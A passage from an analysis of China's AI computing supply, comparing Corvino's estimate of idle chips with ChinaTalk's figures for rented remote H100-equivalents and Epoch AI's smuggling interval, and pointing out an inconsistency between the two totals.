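| 1.59 million H100e (top of Epoch AI's interval) | 3.99 million H100e | 14% |

All four shares are well inside Corvino's range of 10 to 30 percent, so his estimate is as compatible with no smuggling as with the highest amount anyone has modelled.

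The two totals may not cover the same chips. Corvino's 20 percent allows for purchased chips that are not yet running. But over a third of ChinaTalk's supply is remote access to chips abroad, and a company that rents a chip has good reason to keep it in use. If Chinese companies used their 1,026,000 rented H100e only half of the time, that would be the equivalent of 513,000 H100e running continuously. Corvino's figures for inference and training imply only about 271,000 H100e running continuously for all of China's AI. So Chinese companies either rent far less than ChinaTalk estimates, leave most of what they rent idle, or use much more computing power than Corvino found.
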